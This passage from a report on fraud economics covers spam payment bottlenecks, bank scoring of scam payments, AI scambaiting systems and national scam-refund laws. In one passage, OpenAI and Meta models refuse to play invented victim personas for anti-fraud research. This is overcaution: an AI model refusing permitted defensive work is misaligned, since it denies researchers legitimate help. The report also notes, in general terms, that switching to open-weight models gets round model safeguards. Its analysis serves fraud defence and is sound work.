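Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the Storm botnet's emails. Some addresses didn't exist, and many servers refused email from computers on a blacklist of known spam senders. One blacklist included 81 percent of the infected computers that reported back on their deliveries. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of those added later were added within an hour and a half.

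Content filters then removed most of the emails the servers had accepted. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about seven in every 100,000 pharmacy emails into the inbox, Yahoo let in fewer than two, and Hotmail let in none. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the 348 million emails would have reached an inbox, little more than twice the number of visits. So most visitors probably had weaker filters or found the email in their junk folder.

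Filters are a large part of the reason spam earns so little. Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and say the cost would have been much higher if companies had not invested in anti-spam technology. Action against the senders helped too. When one big spammer was shut down in 2009, worldwide email traffic fell by a third, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog post by the editor of the journal that published Rao and Reiley.

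But spammers adapted to each defence. They moved to botnets when blacklists blocked their own computers, and they varied the wording of each email when filters began detecting copies. AI can vary the wording much more, by writing a different message for every recipient. The security systems in the German university experiment caught almost nothing. Blacklists should work better, because they block messages based on the computer that sends them, however well the messages are written.

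### Three banks for 95 percent of the goods

Spammers mostly worked on commission. A company known as an affiliate program ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. It paid independent spammers 30 to 50 percent of each sale they brought in. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined which part of this business would be hardest to replace.

Researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and used software to visit the websites behind them. They focused on medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and traced the shops to 45 affiliate programs and individual shop brands. They then tried to make 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. The card issuer could see which bank had requested each payment.

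A single sale could involve several countries. In one order, a botnet sent an email advertising Viagra that linked to a domain name registered through a Russian company. A computer in China directed the buyer's browser to a shop hosted in Brazil, and the payment page was on a server in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India.

Of the 120 attempted purchases, 76 received a bank's approval, and only 13 banks handled them. Three banks served more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The researchers calculated that share by assuming that all of a program's shops used the same bank, which their repeat purchases almost always confirmed.

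Concentration alone doesn't create a bottleneck. One Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily go elsewhere. The resources differed mainly in how quickly and cheaply a seller could replace them:

| Resource | Typical price | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Under $1 when bought in bulk | Minutes |
| Web server | From $30 a month with a host that ignores complaints | Available on demand |
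| Account for taking card payments | Set-up fees, and often 10% of sales held back | Days or weeks |

Levchenko and colleagues found no one offering a working account for accepting card payments in less than five days, even through a middleman. Few of the thousands of banks would knowingly accept such high-risk merchants.

Sellers could also lose the money their banks held back. Banks commonly kept 10 percent of a risky merchant's sales for 90 to 180 days, in case customers demanded refunds. A shop that took $1 million a month could have up to $600,000 held back at any time, and could lose it all if the bank closed the account over a complaint.

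The researchers proposed that American banks refuse to pay the few banks serving spammers. By making a few test purchases, investigators could update a list of those banks faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Visa and the owners of well-known brands soon tried a different version of this idea. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit of its own product from a spam-advertised shop and complain to the card network. The network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results in *Priceless* by attempting 676 orders from 40 affiliate programs over about two years. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints.

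Accounts nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The team then checked what happened the next time they ordered from the same program:

| Next order after an account went out of use | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

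Complaints forced sellers out of their banks, but most found another. The share of programs that stopped taking the researchers' orders was almost the same with or without a complaint. After a complaint, orders stopped for six of 16 software accounts (38 percent) but only four of 32 pharmacy accounts (13 percent).

The trade in counterfeit software suffered most because one large manufacturer complained about all the sellers and pursued each new account they opened. Within weeks, a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programs selling counterfeit software had closed. Pharmacy sellers suffered too, and one of them wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm", but complaints about them were less thorough and their trade was larger and more profitable.

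These numbers are small, and other things changed at the same time. A Latvian bank that served several software sellers collapsed the month the manufacturer's campaign began, and Visa had tightened its rules a few months earlier. Some sellers had also learned to spot undercover buyers, so a refused order did not always mean that a program had lost its bank. But the forum messages and the sellers' own announcements support the conclusion that the campaign badly damaged the software trade.

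The sellers' countermeasures were expensive. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification from new customers to keep investigators out, and one advertiser reported that only about 10 percent of orders were then completed. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and a software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Two programs that sold software stopped selling products from the company that had complained, and kept their banks.

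Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments could also restrict services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) extends the argument to the abuse of online platforms, arguing that criminals can easily get more accounts and traffic but find it much harder to get more ways of collecting money. The paper draws on the spam studies for this claim, so it adds little independent evidence.

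### How AI-run scams differ from spam

Spam sellers needed card payments partly because they had real customers. In the study by Levchenko and colleagues, 49 of the 56 completed orders arrived. A shop that delivered nothing would have faced many refund demands and soon lost its merchant account. Romance-baiting victims receive nothing, so a scammer could not rely on card payments for long and has little need of them.

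When software sellers lost their card accounts, they tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success. A customer who found Bitcoin awkward could give up or buy elsewhere. But a romance scammer can spend days showing a trusting victim how to buy cryptocurrency, and an AI agent could do the same. Better conversation therefore helps scammers find more victims and lets them choose a payment method that suits them rather than the customer.

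Cryptocurrency fraud already avoids the limit that card networks placed on spam. *Give and Take* (Liu, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) examines scams that promise to multiply any cryptocurrency sent to them. Hundreds of victims lost nearly $4.62 million, an average of more than $4,600 each, in transfers that nobody could reverse. About one in 25,000 views of a scam livestream produced a victim, roughly 500 times the rate for Storm's pharmacy emails, although filters hid most of those emails, while every view reached a screen.

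Low conversion rates held back spam, but they are also less likely to hold back an AI agent. A spammer would have paid nearly $1,000 to send enough email for one sale. The same money would buy about 66,000 of the marketplace conversations in Squire's simulation. If only one of those conversations led to a payment, the cost per sale would match spam's, and a romance-baiting victim may pay thousands of dollars instead of the $100 from a spam sale. The scammer would still have to find 66,000 people willing to talk. But spam's small income is weak evidence that AI-run fraud will stay small, because spammers automated only the first message, not the persuasion.

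Payment can still be the tightest bottleneck, as it was for password thieves, but mule accounts differ from the card accounts that spam sellers used. A spam seller's card account was hard to get and could last a long time. One pharmacy program used the same account in Latvia for more than a year. Mule accounts are easier to find but soon become unusable, and a scammer who moves the money on at once leaves little for the bank to hold. Closing a mule account therefore hurts a scammer far less than closing a card account hurt a spam seller, and it is unlikely that any three banks handle 95 percent of the payments.

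Cryptocurrency exchanges, where thieves often cash out, are the closest modern equivalent of the spammers' banks. *Tracing the Shadows* (2026) identifies them as places where investigators can get stolen funds frozen and use identity records to pursue the account holder. But launderers can get past the identity checks or use mixers, services that combine many people's money to hide where it came from. Exchanges also have no equivalent of Visa, which could threaten a foreign bank with fines or exclusion from its network.

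The spam studies' finding that some resources are harder to replace than others still applies. A scammer who loses an AI account can often switch models in minutes, while a new mule account requires another person or a stolen identity. McCoy and colleagues also found that closing accounts here and there raised sellers' costs, but that driving them out of business took relentless pursuit of every program. With mule accounts, that would mean finding and closing thousands of small accounts quickly, often before the first payment has moved on.

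## Software that detects scams or wastes scammers' time

Scammers move stolen money on so quickly that a bank usually has to stop a scam before the payment leaves. On Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, transfers finish in seconds and the sender's bank can't reverse them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a gang that moved 863,000 reais through four sets of accounts in under five hours, with mules passing money on within two to four minutes of receiving it. In 2025, Pix's recovery scheme returned only 9 percent of the money in claims that banks accepted as fraud.

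Software on the victim's side has an advantage over any safeguard inside an AI model. A scammer can avoid the model's safeguards by switching to an open-weight model, but the victim's money usually still has to go through the victim's bank.

### How banks score payments

A bank's software scores each outgoing payment for how likely it is to be fraud. The version that Zeimarani and colleagues built for a simulation of Pix uses the amount, the time of day, the device and whether the customer has paid the recipient before. It also looks up the recipient's account in a national directory, which gives the account's age, its recent activity and any fraud warnings from other banks. The bank lets low-scoring payments through, blocks the highest-scoring ones and holds those in between for a person to review.

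British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The figure covers only payments that the customer did not make.

For authorised payment scams, the best independent figure comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned. Banks strengthened their controls once they had to refund most victims. In the following year, the value of scams sent over the main instant payment system was about 21 percent (£73 million) lower than in 2023. The refund rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group to rule out other causes. But losses fell most at the firms with the most fraud beforehand, as one would expect if better controls caused the fall.

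UK Finance, however, reports that authorised scams grew by 19 percent in 2025. Both figures can be right, because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when it happened. Victims of investment fraud can take a long time to realise they have been defrauded, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably came from earlier scams. The same delay kept Frontier Economics from assessing long-running scams, so the 21 percent fall it found is weak evidence about romance-baiting.

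### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are scams. Its detector catches 90 percent of the scams and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other payments. That produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are scams. The assumed scam rate is realistic, since Pix customers dispute about 300 of every million transfers and banks accept 56 of those as fraud.

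Catching more scams would hardly raise the share of alerts that are scams, since catching every one would add only ten true alerts. Reducing false positives matters much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest payments instead of 1 percent, about one alert in 12 would be a scam. In the Pix simulation, about one in 16 was.

Holding the payment while someone reviews it or calls the customer also changes the sums. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that a reviewer refuses 55 percent of the payments that social engineering has produced and 3 percent of the honest ones, and typically spends six minutes on each. With those rates, the bank in the example has this choice:

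| | Block every flagged payment | Review each one first |
|---|---|---|
| Scams stopped | 90 | About 50 |
| Honest payments refused | 9,999 | About 300 |
| Staff time | None | About 1,000 hours |

Reviewers clear nearly all the honest customers but also let through almost half of the scams that the software found. If staff cost $30 an hour, the bank spends about $600 for each scam it stops. That is worth spending to stop a $10,000 romance-baiting payment, but not the $35 delivery fee in Squire's simulated marketplace scam. Banks therefore have good reason to concentrate on large payments, which leaves small scams mostly to the platforms where they start. The reviewers' accuracy is an assumption, and real staff could do better or worse.

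### When the customer wants to pay

A thief with a stolen password often uses an unfamiliar device, which gives the bank a clue. That clue is missing in an authorised payment scam, because the victim logs in on their own phone and enters the right codes. Zeimarani and colleagues therefore assume that reviewers stop 85 percent of account takeovers but only 55 percent of social engineering scams.

The victim may also insist on making the payment. Someone who has exchanged affectionate messages with a scammer for weeks may trust the scammer more than a stranger from the bank, and the scammer can coach them on what to tell the bank. An AI agent could do this at any hour.

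Branch staff can still stop some scams by talking to customers, but they don't meet customers who pay from a phone at home. In April 2025, staff at a British bank branch called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and come back to withdraw or send another £15,000. Officers found the roofers waiting outside in their van. According to UK Finance, branch staff across Britain made 12,034 such emergency calls that year and prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 a call.

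Software may help bank staff who speak to possible scam victims by telephone. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) presents a system that tries to identify the type of scam while a bank questions a customer about a flagged payment. In one example, the customer says that someone demanded gift cards to prevent a shutoff. An employee who recognised the story could tell the customer what the scammer was likely to do next, which might be more convincing than a general warning.

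A delay on its own should work best against scams that rely on panic, because it gives the victim time to calm down or ask a relative. It should help less against romance-baiting, where the victim has already had weeks to think. Brazilian banks can hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, and in the simulation any payment that nobody has reviewed by then goes through.

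The usefulness of the delay therefore depends on the team that reviews the alerts. With six reviewers, the bank's software and staff stopped 57 percent of the stolen money before it left victims' accounts. With three, 77 percent of the alerts expired and the share of money stopped fell to 24 percent. When the six reviewers' shifts followed the daily pattern of payments, 2 percent of alerts expired, but 52 percent expired when their hours were spread evenly.

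### Warnings on phones and removals by platforms

Some phones and messaging apps now use AI to follow a call or chat and warn the user if it resembles a scam. These warnings can reach the user while the scammer is still building trust, long before a bank sees a payment. But there is much less public evidence on how much money they save than on the effect of bank controls.

False positives are also a serious problem. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025), a study of language models that check calls as they happen, found that genuine calls often triggered alerts when they involved identity checks, financial details or urgent decisions. One was flagged because an agent used the word "payment" while discussing a fee for changing a booking or order. The software made fewer such mistakes when it had the whole conversation, but a warning at the end of the call may come too late. At an error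 rate of 1 percent, someone who takes ten calls a day would get a false warning about every ten days, and might soon start ignoring the warnings.

Platforms can act earlier still, by removing the adverts and accounts that scammers use to find victims. UK Finance says 66 percent of authorised scams in Britain begin online. When it shared banks' intelligence with a major platform, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts. UK Finance doesn't give the original detection rate, so the platform could have gone from catching 50 of every 100 fraudulent adverts to 65, or from 10 to 13.

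Platforms can remove linked accounts in bulk, as AI providers do, because scammers reuse their equipment and contact details. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* linked more than 30 percent of the incidents it studied to distinct campaigns, the largest of which included 3,809 incidents and all 18 scam types in the study. A platform that identified such a campaign could stop far more fraud than one that waited for separate complaints.

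The number of accounts a platform removes is a poor measure of its success, because scammers can open new ones. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) talked to 568 scam accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. Half of the accounts were less than 60 days old. A platform could treat new accounts with more suspicion, but that would inconvenience many honest new users.

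### Chatterbox and other fake victims

Scambaiting means posing as a victim to waste scammers' time or collect information about them. Volunteers have done this by hand for years, and language models let one organisation hold hundreds of such conversations. When scammers name an account for payment, banks can use that information to find money mules before a real victim pays.

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that emailed 2,638 addresses belonging to known scammers over five months. Scammers answered 1,285 of the emails, and 466 of them revealed details of a mule account, typically after eight messages and just over three days. The company running the system passed these details to banks and the authorities. The system saved staff much of the writing, but they still had to check every message before it went out.

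The yield is modest compared with the 12,438 money mules that British banks disrupted in 2025, according to UK Finance, and some of the 466 scammers may have named the same account. But an account that a bank learns about from a fake victim may not have received any stolen money yet.

Spokoyny and colleagues at the University of California San Diego built a system called Chatterbox to converse with scammers who run slower scams such as romance-baiting. They created 37 fictitious people with life stories, daily routines and AI-made selfies. Over seven weeks in mid-2025, 4,725 suspected scam accounts contacted these personas. The team pursued 568 cases, in which the longer conversations averaged 44 messages over about eight days and one ran to 487 messages. The language model cost about $73 a month.

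The team first tried models from OpenAI and Meta, but the models' safety training often made them refuse to share personal details or follow a scammer's requests, even though the details were invented. The researchers therefore switched to DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese open-weight models. Safeguards in AI models can also hinder people fighting fraud.

Chatterbox collected much more about how scammers build trust than about where the money goes. Scammers used flattery and shared interests in 96 percent of the conversations, but gave a cryptocurrency address in only 3 percent and a Cash App account in 4 percent. They usually gave these details after 70 or more messages. Email scammers in the study by Siadati and colleagues named an account much sooner, so fake victims are probably more useful for finding the money mules behind quick scams than those behind romance-baiting.

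In most conversations, the scammer tested whether the victim was real. Some scammers asked directly, and in 20 percent of conversations they requested a selfie. Others wrote "alaye", a word that Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. Chatterbox replied that it didn't know the word, as an ordinary American would. Humans approved each new conversation, each selfie and each move to another app, so the experiment did not test a fully automatic victim.

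Chatterbox could not make voice or video calls. That may not matter much yet, because human scammers avoid voice calls, which might reveal poor English or a distant location. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* reported this from an August 2026 talk about a similar system. The speaker, Ariana Mirian of BeeSafe AI, had tracked more than 1,000 conversations and found that most scammers were still human. A scammer with a convincing AI voice could demand a call from every target, and fake victims would then need voices too.

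### What happens when both sides automate

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, modelled a contest in which AI agents play both the scammers and the fake victims. The scammer doesn't know which kind of person it is talking to. It starts from the share of fake victims it expects to meet, then updates its estimate after each reply using Bayes' rule:

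New p = p·P(reply | real) / [p·P(reply | real) + (1 − p)·P(reply | fake)]

- p is the scammer's estimate of the probability that the victim is real.
- P(reply | real) is the probability that a real victim would give such a reply.
- P(reply | fake) is the probability that a fake victim would.

If 30 percent of contacts are fake, the scammer starts with a probability p of 0.7 that a contact is real. Suppose fake victims reply suspiciously 40 percent of the time and real ones 20 percent of the time. One suspicious reply lowers p to about 0.54, and after a few more the scammer may give up. In the model, the scammer loses 5 points for each turn with a fake victim and 20 for abandoning a conversation, and gains 100 when a real victim pays.

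With these values, scamming becomes unprofitable when fake victims make up about 55 to 60 percent of contacts. They reveal the most mule accounts at a lower share, around 45 percent, because scammers who expect more fakes abandon conversations before naming an account. At 80 percent, they abandon 78 percent of all conversations. Satyam and colleagues present these thresholds as properties of their model rather than forecasts. (Siadati works for Cybera, a company in this business.)

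The number of conversations with fake victims needed to wipe out a scam's profit depends on what each conversation costs the scammer, and AI cuts that cost drastically. In the report's earlier invented example, the human-run scam with the absurd opening message made $92,000 at $50 a conversation, so about 1,840 such conversations would wipe out its profit. The automated scam made $197,000 at $0.50 a conversation, so it would take about 395,000, nearly four for every person the scammer contacted.

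Scammers do become more careless with their accounts when conversation costs them less. When Satyam and colleagues cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, the share of fake victims that obtained account details rose from 22 to 32 percent, but scammers also earned more. Fake victims are therefore more useful against automated scams for finding mule accounts than for wasting time.

Satyam and colleagues also conclude that defenders gain if both sides improve at the same pace. They rate scammers' ability to detect fake victims, and the fake victims' ability to imitate real ones, on scales from 0 to 1. When both ratings are 0, 23 percent of fake victims obtain an account. The share falls to 12 percent if detection alone rises to 0.5, but reaches 37 percent if imitation also rises to 0.75.

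Imitation is ahead of detection at every point of the comparison after the start, so the two don't really advance at an equal pace. There is also no reason to think that a tenth of a point is equally hard to gain on both scales. When detection is perfect and imitation reaches only 0.5, the share falls to 9 percent. The model supports the narrower conclusion that good imitation makes better detection less useful to scammers.

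Every simulated campaign ended when the scammer ran out of mule accounts. The scammer started with 50 accounts and could not add more, while the defenders had 1,000 email identities. Real gangs keep recruiting mules, so the outcome against them would depend on whether banks could close accounts faster than gangs replaced them.

### Shared data, time and a reason to pay

An account number obtained by a fake victim is useful only if a bank acts on it, and that bank is often not the one that found it. Shared data also makes payment scoring much more accurate. When Zeimarani and colleagues removed the national directory's statistics on receiving accounts from their software, the share of stolen money it stopped before payment fell from 57 to 30 percent, and the share of alerts that were real scams fell by more than half. These figures are probably optimistic, because simulated mule accounts are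 easier to recognise than real ones, but a bank that sees only its own customer still lacks information about the receiving account. *CASE* (2025), which describes an AI system for gathering information about payment scams, proposes sharing anonymised findings among financial institutions for similar reasons.

Banks also need permission to hold a payment a customer has ordered. Without it, they may have to either refuse the payment outright or let it through, even when an alert is accurate. A longer hold would give reviewers more time but would also delay more rent, wages and house purchases. Frontier Economics found that Britain's stronger controls appeared to make some payments more troublesome, with limited evidence of wider harm.

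British payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention, claims and administration after the refund rule began. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* attributes the banks' efforts to the rule's financial incentive. The consumer group also says Britain will not start enforcing its rules on fraudulent advertising until at least 2027. Until then, a platform that screens adverts more strictly pays for the reviewers and loses some advertising income, while banks and their customers get most of the savings.

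## Laws that make banks, platforms and telecoms pay for scams

When a customer sends £10,000 to a scammer and nobody can get it back, the loss can fall on the customer, the bank that sent the money, the bank that received it, or the platform or telephone company that carried the scammer's messages. Britain, Singapore, Australia and the European Union have each divided the loss differently, while the United States mostly leaves it with the customer.

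### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it.

Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to scams, and new software costing £1 million a year would prevent £3 million of that. If customers bear the losses, the software costs the bank £1 million a year and saves it nothing. If the bank has to refund those losses, buying the software leaves it £2 million a year better off. Customers can't buy the same protection, because they can't see, for example, that the account they're paying is a week old and has already received money from six strangers.

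Sharing the loss weakens a bank's incentive to prevent scams. Suppose software that costs £1 million would prevent £3 million of scam losses. A bank that refunds half of those losses would save £1.5 million in refunds, so it would gain £500,000 by buying the software. If the price rose to £2 million, the bank would lose £500,000 by buying it, even though the software would prevent more loss than it cost.

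A scam payment also makes the bank liable for a refund whether a trafficked worker or an AI agent talked the customer into it. If AI agents made scams more common, banks would owe more refunds and have more reason to spend money on prevention.

There may be no single company that can prevent a given scam at the lowest cost. A platform can remove an advert before anyone sees it, a telephone company can block a text message, and a bank can hold a payment, but each sees only part of the fraud.

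### Britain: refunds from both banks

Britain has the most generous rule. Seers, writing for Reuters in June 2026, called Britain the only country that requires refunds for authorised payment scams. Since October 2024 the victim's bank has had to refund up to £85,000 a claim, normally within five business days. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.

Refunds previously depended on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed it refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses, according to Frontier Economics, while other firms, excluding one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17 percent. Receiving banks generally paid nothing, although they provided the accounts that money mules used.

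The bank can refuse a refund if the customer was not careful enough, for example because they ignored a relevant warning. It can also deduct up to £100 from a refund. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it much harder for them to protect themselves.

Firms that had never signed the code took the deduction of up to £100 in 93 percent of cases, and signatories did so in 53 percent. A bank that deducts the full £100 owes nothing for a $35 delivery fee like the one in Squire's simulation, so the rule gives it no reason to stop such a scam. Cheap AI conversation could shift more fraud to amounts below £100.

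The rule also leaves out payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts, all common routes in romance-baiting. Victims have to report the scam within 13 months, but in 594 investment fraud cases handled by the claims company Refundee, victims took up to 18 months on average to report. The rule therefore protects people best against quick domestic scams.

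### What the British rule has achieved

Customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, of which 301,500 qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms refunded 88 percent of the money in the qualifying claims. In the year to March 2026, they paid out £249.6 million.

The refund rate is lower when measured against all confirmed losses, including those the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics found that this rate rose from 54 to 65 percent. It ranged from 21 to 94 percent between firms, partly because they record claims differently.

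The strongest evidence that liability led to prevention comes from the receiving banks, because almost none of them had paid for scams before. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by between 52 and 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23 percent, and some didn't cut them at all. Some of the improvement at the worst firms would probably have happened anyway, because firms tend to do better after an unusually bad year. But the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best, and one bad year can't explain a gap that large.

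Newer figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that victims lost £316 million to authorised payment scams in the first half of 2026, 22 percent more than a year earlier. Cases rose 25 percent to 138,345.

Late reports of old investment scams explain less of this rise than of the one in 2025. About 69 percent of the new cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice when the goods fail to arrive. Also, an investment scam reported in early 2026 after an 18-month delay would have begun around the time the refund rule took effect.

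The regulator's narrower count, which covers domestic transfers by consumers, small businesses and charities, has been steadier. Firms closed about 58,400 qualifying claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6 percent fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. The rule seems to have forced banks to improve their controls, but it has not stopped scammers from finding new victims or other ways to take payment.

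The Payment Systems Regulator and UK Finance have both claimed support from the data. The regulator's managing director said in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that "APP [authorised push payment] reimbursement is working". UK Finance replied that refunds were "not stopping fraud". They could both be right, since fraud can grow and still be lower than it would have been without the rule.

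The UK government plans to merge the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) into another body. The PSR keeps its powers until Parliament passes the necessary law, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026).

### Singapore: a fixed order of liability

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of official guidelines, took effect in December 2024. It covers phishing scams in which a victim enters account details on a fake website and the scammer uses them to take money.

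The framework assigns the loss in a fixed order. The bank pays the full loss if it failed in any of its listed duties, such as sending instant alerts about outgoing payments or imposing a 12-hour wait after a customer sets up a new digital security token. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed in one of its own, such as filtering text messages for known phishing links, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

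Suppose a scammer takes S$20,000 this way. An investigator can decide who pays by working through a short list of duties, which is quicker than arguing over whether each company behaved reasonably. But a company that has met those duties gains nothing under the framework by doing more. British banks can owe a refund even when their controls worked as intended, so they have a reason to improve them. This difference matters more if AI lets scammers change their methods faster than officials can rewrite the list.

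The framework excludes scams in which the victim approves the payment, so it does not cover romance-baiting. Singapore addresses those scams partly through the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025. If the police reasonably believe that someone is about to send money to a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a total of about six months.

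This power is meant for customers who insist on paying, a problem that refunds can't solve. A restriction gives relatives and police weeks to persuade the customer, much longer than a bank's hold on a suspicious payment. But it stops adults from spending their own money, and the police will sometimes be wrong. The law treats a restriction as a last resort and lets people ask for money for living expenses.

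### Australia: duties for three industries

The Australian Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It is aimed first at banks, telephone companies and digital platforms, including social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging.

The framework requires these businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, to respond to victims, and to have proper internal policies for doing so. Each sector's code adds more specific duties. For the most serious breaches, a company can face a penalty of more than A$50 million, or a larger sum based on its turnover or what it gained.

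A business that blocks a legitimate activity has some protection from being sued if it acted in good faith on information about a suspected scam. The protection lasts up to 28 days while the business investigates, and the block has to be proportionate. This should make companies less afraid of mistakes, but it leaves more of the loss with the customers and advertisers they wrongly block.

Victims do not get an automatic refund. They can sue, or they can complain to the business and then to an independent ombudsman, which can divide compensation among several companies. Either route depends on showing that a company failed in its duties. Victims rarely know what a bank's software detected or how many earlier reports a platform had received, so the complaints system has to get that information from the companies.

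The duties bind an industry only after the government designates it. In November 2025 the Treasury proposed starting the designations in July 2026 and bringing in the codes later. Even on that timetable, the framework would have operated for only a few months by late 2026, which is too short to judge its effect on losses.

### The European Union: some refunds, and a bill for platforms

Under the European Union's new payment rules, banks will have to refund customers who approve a payment because a scammer impersonated the bank, provided they report the fraud to the police. For other frauds, a payment company will cover the customer's full loss if it lacked adequate prevention measures, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Payment companies will also have to check that the recipient's name matches the account number.

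In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the lawmaker René Repasi describes a provision that makes platforms "where fraud started" liable too. If someone has told a platform about fraudulent content and the platform doesn't remove it, the platform must compensate banks that have refunded the victims.

A platform therefore owes banks nothing under this provision for victims who paid before anyone reported the advert. If victims lose €50,000 to an advert on its first day and the platform removes it as soon as someone reports it that evening, the banks and their customers bear the whole loss. The rule gives platforms a reason to remove adverts quickly but little reason to screen them first, and a scammer with automated tools can post a new advert as soon as the old one disappears.

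Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted the package on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. The regulation will apply 18 to 21 months after official publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. The earliest it could apply is therefore spring 2028.

| | Britain | Singapore | Australia | European Union |
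|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2024 | December 2024 | After each industry's designation | 2028 at the earliest |
| Who pays the victim | The two banks, half each | The bank, or else the telephone company | Any covered business at fault | The bank |
| Must a company be at fault? | No | Yes | Yes | Not if the scammer posed as the bank |
| Scams in which the victim approves the payment | Domestic bank transfers | Not covered | Covered | Some |
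| Liability of platforms | None | None | If they fail in their duties | To banks, if they leave up reported fraud |

None of the four systems guarantees a refund to a victim who answers a fake investment advert, buys £20,000 of cryptocurrency through an account in their own name and sends it to the scammer. The British rule does not cover the payment to the exchange, and Singapore's framework does not cover payments the victim approved. In Australia and the EU, a refund would depend on a failure by one of the companies. These laws give banks the weakest incentive to prevent this kind of fraud, which brings the scam compounds much of their income.

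### The United States: little protection for victims who approve a payment

Regulation E, the American rule on unauthorised transfers, does not usually cover transfers that customers were tricked into making. Satyam and colleagues cite a 2024 Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks that own Zelle, an instant payment network, refunded victims of authorised payment scams only 12 percent of the time in 2023.

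British firms outside the voluntary code refunded 17 percent of losses that year. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that banks in both countries behave similarly when they have no duty to refund losses and have not promised to.

The Senate also found that when customers reported unauthorised payments, the three banks refunded them only 38 percent of the time, down from 62 percent in 2019. Some of the rejected claims may have been mistaken or false, but a right to a refund is worth less if the bank that would pay it also decides whether the customer approved the transfer.

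### Why platforms may spend too little on prevention

An advertising platform earns money each time it shows a fraudulent advert or someone clicks on one, while a bank earns very little from a fraudulent transfer.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the internal documents, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the adverts most likely to be scams. It banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud, and charged many advertisers below that threshold higher prices instead.

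Requiring strong evidence before banning an advertiser protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans, but it also protects the platform's income. Suppose an advertiser wants to spend $1,000, has an 80 percent chance of being a scammer, and would take $5,000 from victims if it is one. Banning it would prevent an expected loss of $4,000 and cost the platform $1,000 in income. A platform that owes victims nothing keeps the advertiser. If the platform had to cover a third of the losses, it would expect to owe about $1,333, which is more than it would lose by banning the advertiser. One in five advertisers banned at this level of certainty would be honest, so a liability law would also need to include a quick appeals process.

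Regulators can fine platforms without making them compensate anyone. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission concludes that Meta did too little to protect users from millions of scam adverts, which EU users saw billions of times. It says Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted scam adverts in large numbers, "often in an automated way". Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and it can still answer them before any final decision.

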